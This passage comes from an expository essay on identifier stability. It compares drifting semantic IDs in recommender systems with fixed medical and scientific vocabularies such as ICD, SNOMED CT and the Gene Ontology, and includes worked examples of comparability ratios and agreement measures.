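Recommendation systems also drift because their catalogues change. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, report that half of the ads in Meta's system at a given time were gone six days later. Such systems usually give each item a random number and use it to look up a learned vector in a table. When there are more items than rows, unrelated items share a row, so a row trained on pizza ads may soon represent shoe ads.

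A semantic ID replaces the random number with a short series of codes computed from the item's content. An encoder turns the item's text or images into a vector, and residual quantisation turns the vector into codes, using one codebook per position. Suppose the first codebook has the entries 1 = (4, 4) and 2 = (−4, 4), and the second has 1 = (3, 0), 2 = (−3, 0) and 3 = (1, −1). For an item at (5.2, 2.9), the nearest entry in the first codebook is entry 1, (4, 4). Subtracting it leaves a residual of (1.2, −1.1), and the nearest entry to that residual in the second codebook is entry 3, (1, −1). The item's semantic ID is 1-3, which stands for (4, 4) + (1, −1) = (5, 3).

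The early codes are coarse and the later ones are finer. In Meta's illustration, the first code might mean food, the first two together might mean pizza, and all three might mean pizza ads in English. A new pizza ad shares codes with old ones, so the system can apply what it learned from ads that no longer run. Meta measured a 0.15% gain in its live system and less variation in its predictions for the same item. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) cites deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta as evidence that the codes make embeddings more stable.

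That stability depends on freezing the quantiser, which assigns the codes. In *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs*, Singh, Vu and colleagues (2023) at YouTube trained the quantiser once and then froze it. A quantiser trained on older videos gave ranking results comparable to those of one trained on more recent videos, so an old quantiser remains useful for some time. The two may still give the same video different codes.

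### What updates do to the codes

Codes can change even without retraining. Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, rearranged product text without changing any words, for example by moving the title from after the description to before it. With one widely used encoder, the old and new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and a search with the rearranged text still ranked the right product first in more than 99% of cases. But 38.4% of products received a different semantic ID, with a range of 14.0% to 73.5% across methods and product types.

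In the example codebooks, an item at (0.1, 4) has the code 1-2. Moving it by 0.2 to (−0.1, 4) changes its first code, which reverses the residual, so the new code is 2-1. Every position has changed, although the two codes stand for the nearby points (1, 4) and (−1, 4). Wang and Li found that in real codes, too, the broad neighbourhood was often steadier than the exact symbols. With one method, products kept 97.6% of their ten nearest neighbours after the rearrangement, compared with 92.7% for the original vectors. However, the codes lost detail, recovering on average only 32.2% of the encoder's nearest neighbours.

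Retraining the system that assigns the codes changes far more of them. Many recommenders base codes partly on which items people use together, and these patterns shift. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) compared behaviour-based embeddings of a million artists three weeks apart, and the median artist kept about 37 of its 50 nearest neighbours. In *Drift-Aware Continual Tokenization for Generative Recommendation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a system that gives each item three codes on successive periods of Amazon shopping data. On average, an update changed the first code for 70.5% of tools and at least one code for 99.99%.

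A recommender that has learned the old codes cannot use the new ones. On beauty products, after the first period, it put the right item in its top ten in 4.4% of cases with no updates, but in only 1.0% when just the coder was updated. Feng and colleagues reduced the disruption by estimating which items had really changed in use and penalising movement in the rest. They also kept an item's later codes unless its first one changed. With these limits, 13 to 46% of tools changed code. When the recommender was fine-tuned each time, their system put the right tool in its top ten in 3.7% of cases in the last period, compared with 3.1% with fixed codes and 3.2% with unrestricted updates.

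In *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval* (2026), Baikalov, Bagautdinov and Muravyov tried to undo the renumbering instead. They computed new codes from recent user behaviour, then matched them to the old codes by the items they had in common, as one can with any renumbered codebook. The table shows the share of users' later choices that appeared among 500 recommendations.

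| Treatment of codes | Beauty products | Music | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep old codes, fine-tune recommender | 16.5% | 11.2% | 35.1% |
| New codes, fine-tune recommender | 15.7% | 11.0% | 39.5% |
| New codes paired with old, fine-tune recommender | 17.6% | 11.7% | 40.4% |
| New codes, retrain recommender from scratch | 19.9% | 11.3% | 39.1% |

Pairing old and new codes helped on all three datasets, so part of the change in the codes was only renumbering. For short videos, retraining from scratch took 8.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning saves computation because it starts with the old recommender, and Baikalov and colleagues got the same saving with unpaired codes. On beauty products, full retraining was still clearly better than fine-tuning.

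Recommending new items requires changing the recommender as well as the codes. In *SIDScope*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined a published update that supplied codes for 275 items that had none and changed 23.6% of codes. The old recommender's results for existing items barely changed, but it never recommended a new item that a user later chose. After fine-tuning, its top 20 included the chosen new item in 12.0 to 12.7% of cases. Ding and colleagues did not give a recommender with unchanged codes the same extra training, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement on existing items came from learning the new codes.

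### What makes the repair possible

Operators can repair drift in these systems because they still have the original documents and can encode them again. A full repair requires running the new model over the whole collection, now or later, and building a new index. Discrete codes don't avoid this work, since a new coder has to process the catalogue again and the recommender has to learn the new codes. Freezing the encoder would keep dense vectors as stable as codes, and a small change in wording alters the vectors less than it alters the codes.

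Every partial repair relies on the arbitrary number attached to each document or product, which retraining doesn't change. Vejendla uses it to pair a document's old and new vectors, Ma and colleagues use it to carry links from one graph to the next, and Baikalov and colleagues use it to count the items that two codes share. No update creates a reason to change the number, because it contains no information about the item.

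## The record of vocabularies with fixed identifiers

Doctors, statisticians and biologists have used vocabularies with published identifiers for decades, and the history of these vocabularies shows how fixed the identifiers are in practice. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) sorts deaths and diagnoses into categories for counting. SNOMED CT is a more detailed list of medical concepts for patient records. The Gene Ontology covers what the products of genes do in cells. Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, assigns identifiers to almost anything, including people, places and government agencies.

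### Rules for merging and retiring identifiers

SNOMED CT has a new release every month. Its main principle, according to SNOMED International's *Versioning*, is that an identifier keeps its meaning even when editors change the concept's logical definition, which is its machine-readable set of links to other concepts. The concept's full name establishes that meaning. Editors never reuse an identifier. When they retire a concept, they mark it inactive, keep publishing it and record the reason. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* explains that the reason determines how the old concept links to current ones.

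| Reason for retiring a concept | Link to current concepts |
|---|---|
| It duplicates another concept | "Same as", to exactly one |
| Correcting its name may change its meaning | "Replaced by", to exactly one |
| It is ambiguous | "Possibly equivalent to", to one or more |
| It is outdated | None, one replacement, or several possible ones |
| Nobody can determine its meaning | None |

A program can follow the first two kinds of link. If an ambiguous concept has several possible equivalents, someone has to reread the patient's record to choose one.

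Biologists have a similar rule against redefinition. The OBO Foundry sets standards for a family of ontologies that includes the Gene Ontology. Its *Stability of Term Meaning* requires editors to create a new term with a new identifier if a change would substantially alter what the old term refers to, so any program can detect the change as an added term. When editors merge two Gene Ontology terms with the same meaning, the remaining term keeps the other's identifier as a secondary ID, according to Gene Ontology's *GO term elements*.

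Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* tells editors to check how biologists have used a term before merging it into another, because that use may not match the other term's meaning. Users may also have to make a judgement when editors retire a term. Documentation by INCATools, a project that makes ontology software, shows the entry for GO:0000005, "ribosomal chaperone activity", which editors retired because it described a class of gene products and a biological process instead of a molecular function. The entry points to three other terms, so no single term can automatically replace GO:0000005 in a database that used it.

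Wikidata relies more on custom to keep its identifiers stable. PID4NFDI's *Wikidata ID* attributes their persistence to community governance and editorial practice. Code the City's *Getting rid of duplicates on Wikidata* (2023) describes three items that represented the same government body, Marine Scotland. Editors generally merge such duplicates instead of deleting them, because other items may link to any of them. After a merge, the old identifiers redirect to the surviving one.

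Redirects do not update everything that uses the old identifier. A discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikidata and its sister projects, concerns a portrait whose description still pointed to a merged item. A volunteer's program repairs such links within Wikidata, but this link was outside Wikidata. In another Phabricator discussion, *SPARQL shows redirect with original data months after merge*, a user reports that Wikidata's query service still returned an item's old data long after editors had merged it, even though the identifier redirected correctly.

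The ICD has reused symbols between its major revisions. In the ninth revision (ICD-9), V01 belonged to a section on contact with health services and other factors that influence health. In the tenth (ICD-10), it belongs to transport accidents. A database therefore needs to store the revision with the code, because "V01" alone is ambiguous.

### How much changes in an update

The United States uses expanded versions of ICD-10 for hospital diagnoses and procedures, and updates them every year. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported the changes to the diagnosis codes for October 2025, and ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* reports those for October 2026. CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare health programme, published the figures for procedures. For SNOMED CT, the table uses the concepts in its official map to ICD-10, as listed in SNOMED International's *SNOMED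 CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026).

| Update | Added | Deleted or retired | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diagnosis codes, October 2025 | 487 | 28 | 38 |
| US diagnosis codes, October 2026 | 190 | 30 | 4 |
| US procedure codes, October 2026 | 103 | 38 | 3 |
| SNOMED CT concepts mapped to ICD-10, July 2026 | 84 | 54 | 58 |

The October 2026 update deleted about one in 2,000 of the 79,193 existing procedure codes. In the shopping experiments of Feng and colleagues, an unrestricted update changed the learned codes of almost every tool. Measured by the share of existing codes that an update changes or deletes, a published list is far more stable, although some updates are large. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2017 International Edition* (2017) added 10,773 concepts, more than half of them parts of the body.

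Counts of new and deleted codes do not include changes in the hierarchy. Medical researchers often select patients by searching for a concept and everything below it. If editors move "disease A" out from under "lung disease", a search for lung diseases no longer finds patients with disease A, even though no identifier has changed. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* reports this problem in a large international research network. It also reports that some codes moved between tables of the network's shared database format when their category changed, which affected later searches for them.

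Such moves often follow changes in medical knowledge. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* announces a revision of the concepts for neuroendocrine tumours to match the newest World Health Organization classification. In Stakelum's proposal, a concept's place in a hierarchy supplies part of its meaning, so a change like this would alter that part even if the identifier stayed the same.

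Editors also change names. *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT* reports that the concept "Entire right side of face" was later renamed "Entire right half of face". The study counted 23 concepts whose names and logical definitions both changed between March 2021 and September 2022. These cases are not necessarily redefinitions, because a new name can express the old meaning more clearly. But in SNOMED CT the name establishes the meaning, so someone has to judge whether each edit changed it.

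### The same deaths under two revisions

The United States switched its death statistics from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 1999. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total. Statisticians had already classified these deaths under ICD-9, and now classified them again under ICD-10. For each cause, the comparability ratio is

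C = (deaths under ICD-10) / (deaths under ICD-9)

Since the deaths are the same, a ratio different from 1 can only come from the classification and how people or programs apply it.

| Cause | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.55 |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.19 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.00 |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.83 |

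For influenza and pneumonia together, the ratio was 0.6982. Death statistics count one underlying cause per person, and ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a certificate lists a stroke and pneumonia, coders using ICD-10 are more likely to attribute the death to the stroke.

The official figures show 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, a fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144, an estimate of what ICD-10 would have counted that year. Measured from that estimate, the fall is only 0.7%. Someone who ignored the change of revision might have thought that deaths had really fallen by 30.7%.

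The correction for Alzheimer's disease is less reliable. Recorded deaths rose 96%, from 22,725 in 1998 to 44,535 in 1999. CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a final ratio of 1.5812 for converting between the two revisions, which raises the 1998 figure to 35,933 and reduces the increase to 24%. But that ratio comes from deaths in 1996, and it was outdated by 1998 because doctors were more often using phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 put under presenile dementia. Adding the 15,672 deaths from presenile dementia in 1998 to the 22,725 from Alzheimer's gives 38,397, so the increase was probably nearer 16%.

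The ratio could also be wrong for a particular state. Oregon advised against applying the national ratio for Alzheimer's disease to its own figures because the state had already been grouping the two dementia codes.

A category can have a ratio of 1 even if the deaths assigned to it have changed. The kidney cancer total would be the same if 200 deaths left the category and 200 others entered it. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* therefore looked at individual deaths. The study calculated sensitivity, the share of deaths in a category under one revision that are also in it under the other. Sensitivity ranged from 0.26, where about three in four deaths changed category, to 1.00.

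Adding a code can also change what related codes cover. ICD-10 added a code for certain chronic obstructive lung diseases, which took in deaths that ICD-9 classified as bronchitis, emphysema or asthma. The category "bronchitis, chronic and unspecified" kept its name, but its ratio was 0.39.

Changes to these vocabularies include reassignment and redefinition. Redefinition can affect a named category or group as well as a code.

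| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Unspecified lupus moves from a tuberculosis code (017.0) to a lupus code (L93) | Reassignment |
| Septic shock moves from code 785.5 to A41.9 | Reassignment |
| A merged Wikidata item redirects to another identifier | Reassignment |
| "Alzheimer's disease" starts to include Alzheimer's-type dementia | Redefinition of a named category |
| V01 changes from contact with health services to transport accidents | Redefinition of a code |
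| Editors move a concept into the group below "lung disease" | Redefinition of the group |

### What a maintained list makes possible

Anderson and colleagues could calculate these ratios because both revisions had published rules and the original certificates still existed. The history is even easier to recover in SNOMED CT, because each release includes files with every past version of every concept. A program can therefore look up how a concept was logically defined on the day a doctor recorded it. Embedding models come with no comparable log, so an engineer who replaces one can compare the old and new vectors but can't tell from them why something changed.

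Fixed identifiers also allow exact queries. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a query that takes the retired concept 224799004, "Unfamiliar environment (environment)", and finds its replacement, 1186687002, "Unfamiliar environment (finding)". The tool looks up the replacement in a published table, so any hospital that runs the query on the same release gets the same result. A nearest-vector search would probably find the replacement too, but it would also return a nearest neighbour for a concept that has no valid replacement.

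Someone still has to apply the table to old records. *Harmonizing UK primary care prescription records for research* deals with the British health service's dictionary of medicines, where codes can change when a manufacturer discontinues a product or a supplier changes its name. Old patient records keep the old codes, so the researchers combined releases of the dictionary from 2014 to 2024 into one lookup file and mapped each medicine to its most recent code. Records with retired codes were still readable, but a search for the current code alone would have missed them.

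Some old codes have no current equivalent. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns researchers about this problem with ambiguous or deprecated concepts. The study used a British table that grades each link from an old concept to a current one on a four-level scale. At one end, the current concept always covers the old one, and at the other, the old concept had at least two distinct meanings. The table shows which links are uncertain, but it cannot show which meaning a doctor intended.

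Two organisations can also share a code if they use the same version of the list. National editions of SNOMED CT can bring a retired concept back into use. SNOMED International's *Management of Inactivated International Concepts within an Extension* warns that several countries may do this with conflicting interpretations, so they should not exchange such concepts across borders.

### Choosing an identifier for a piece of text

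Using a list of identifiers requires choosing which one a piece of text should receive. This is called entity linking, or clinical coding when the text is a medical record and the identifiers are codes. If a note contains the word "cold", a linking system first finds the word and then lists candidates, such as the common cold, a feeling of being cold, and chronic obstructive lung disease, which doctors sometimes abbreviate to COLD. It then uses the rest of the note to choose between them.

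American death statistics show how difficult this step can be even with fixed rules. One program assigned codes to the terms on each certificate, and a second used decision tables to select the underlying cause. The programs rejected about 20% of the 2.3 million certificates from 1996, either because they did not recognise a term or because a person had to examine the cause carefully. That left more than 450,000 certificates for human coders, who had finished only 13,703 when Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary results.

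The programs also mistakenly put some deaths from viral hepatitis under a code for its later effects, which accounts for part of the low ratio in the table. For bacterial sepsis in newborns, software errors were the main reason for a ratio of 0.91, and Anderson and colleagues expected that correcting them would turn the apparent decrease into an increase. The number of deaths recorded under an unchanged code therefore depended on the version of the software.

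Reinterpreting the rules can have a similar effect. Under ICD-10, coders could not assume that an accident involved a motor vehicle unless the certificate made that explicit, so the ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.85. American officials then decided that coders could assume this for accidents on a highway or road. The decision raised the ratio to 0.98 and reassigned thousands of deaths, although no identifiers changed.

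People can also choose a concept from the wrong part of a vocabulary. The researchers who translated old patient definitions into SNOMED CT note that some staff may have recorded cancer diagnoses with concepts intended for laboratory reports on tissue. A program that searches only the diagnosis section of the hierarchy would miss those patients.

Replacing a rule-based program with a learned model adds another source of change. Many linking systems represent both the text and the candidate concepts as vectors and rank the candidates by similarity, so retraining can change which code a borderline note receives. A hospital can count these changes using the death statisticians' method, by running both versions of the model on the same notes. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 notes about diabetes, where E10 is the code for type 1 and E11 is the code for type 2.

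| | New model: E11 | New model: E10 | Total, old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: E11 | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model: E10 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total, new model | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The comparability ratio is exactly 1 for both codes, so a chart of monthly totals would show no change. But 60 patients have a different code, and 30% of those with E10 under the old model no longer have it. A study of type 1 diabetes that selected patients by code would therefore include a substantially different group.

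The overall agreement of 94% also looks better than it is, because E11 is so common. Two systems that each assigned E11 to a random 90% of notes would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human coders, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that is possible:

(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

The same calculation works for two people, two versions of a model, or a person and a model. It measures consistency, not accuracy, since two coders can agree on a wrong code.

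The hospital then has to decide what to do with its old notes. If it keeps their codes, the records stay stable, but trends may show a jump on the day the new model starts, as pneumonia deaths did in 1999. If it recodes all notes with the new model, the trends become consistent but old records change. Freezing the model avoids both problems until the list gains codes that the model never learned to assign.

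### Missing concepts and disputed boundaries

No vocabulary with fixed identifiers is complete. One study used SNOMED CT's logical definitions to propose concepts that seemed to be missing from the March 2021 version. By September 2022, SNOMED CT contained 91 of them, of which 23 had been there all along under different names and 68 were new. Doctors who needed one of those 68 concepts in 2021 had to choose a broader one, combine several codes or write ordinary text.

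Editors also leave out concepts on purpose. In July 2026 they retired 11 concepts for "awaiting" a procedure, without replacement, because these describe administration rather than a patient's health. A hospital still needs to know who is waiting for an operation, so it must record this in another system or maintain its own codes.

Other problems arise because different users need boundaries in different places. Some researchers want to include gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, in a group of diabetes patients and others don't, but the hierarchy places it either inside the group or outside. Graded properties such as birth weight present the same difficulty. ICD-10 has one code for babies with extremely low birth weight, up to 999 grams, and another for those from 1,000 to 2,499 grams. A baby of 1,000 grams therefore shares a code with one of 2,499 grams but not with one of 999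 grams. This information is lost unless the record also contains the weight.

Maintaining these lists takes continuing work by both editors and users. Anderson and colleagues report that the American switch to ICD-10 for death statistics took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and other specialists more than seven years. The annual updates are much smaller, but CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) still instructs the companies that process Medicare claims to review every local automated check that contains a diagnosis or procedure code, then update and test it as needed.

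### Searching with identifiers and vectors together

A search system can use embeddings to cover some of the gaps in a list. It can collect every record with a given identifier, follow the hierarchy to related identifiers, and add records whose vectors are close to the query. The last step can help with synonyms, which sharply reduced the performance of exact word matching in the earlier test by Weller and colleagues. It can also find a note that describes a disease without naming it, even if the note has no code.

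Suppose 100 notes concern type 2 diabetes and coders have assigned the code E11 to 80 of them. If a vector search finds 15 of the other 20, a search that uses both codes and vectors finds 95. After retraining, the vector search might find only 10 of those 20, which lowers the total to 90. The 80 coded notes still appear, so the identifiers limit how much a change of embedding model can harm the results.

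A combined search can return the mistakes of both methods. If 5 notes are wrongly coded E11 and the vector search adds 20 irrelevant notes, the combined search returns all 25. Ranking the results can push some of these down the list, but if a model does the ranking, retraining it may change the order. If the same model also assigns the codes, retraining can affect both parts of the search at once, unless the hospital keeps the old assignments.
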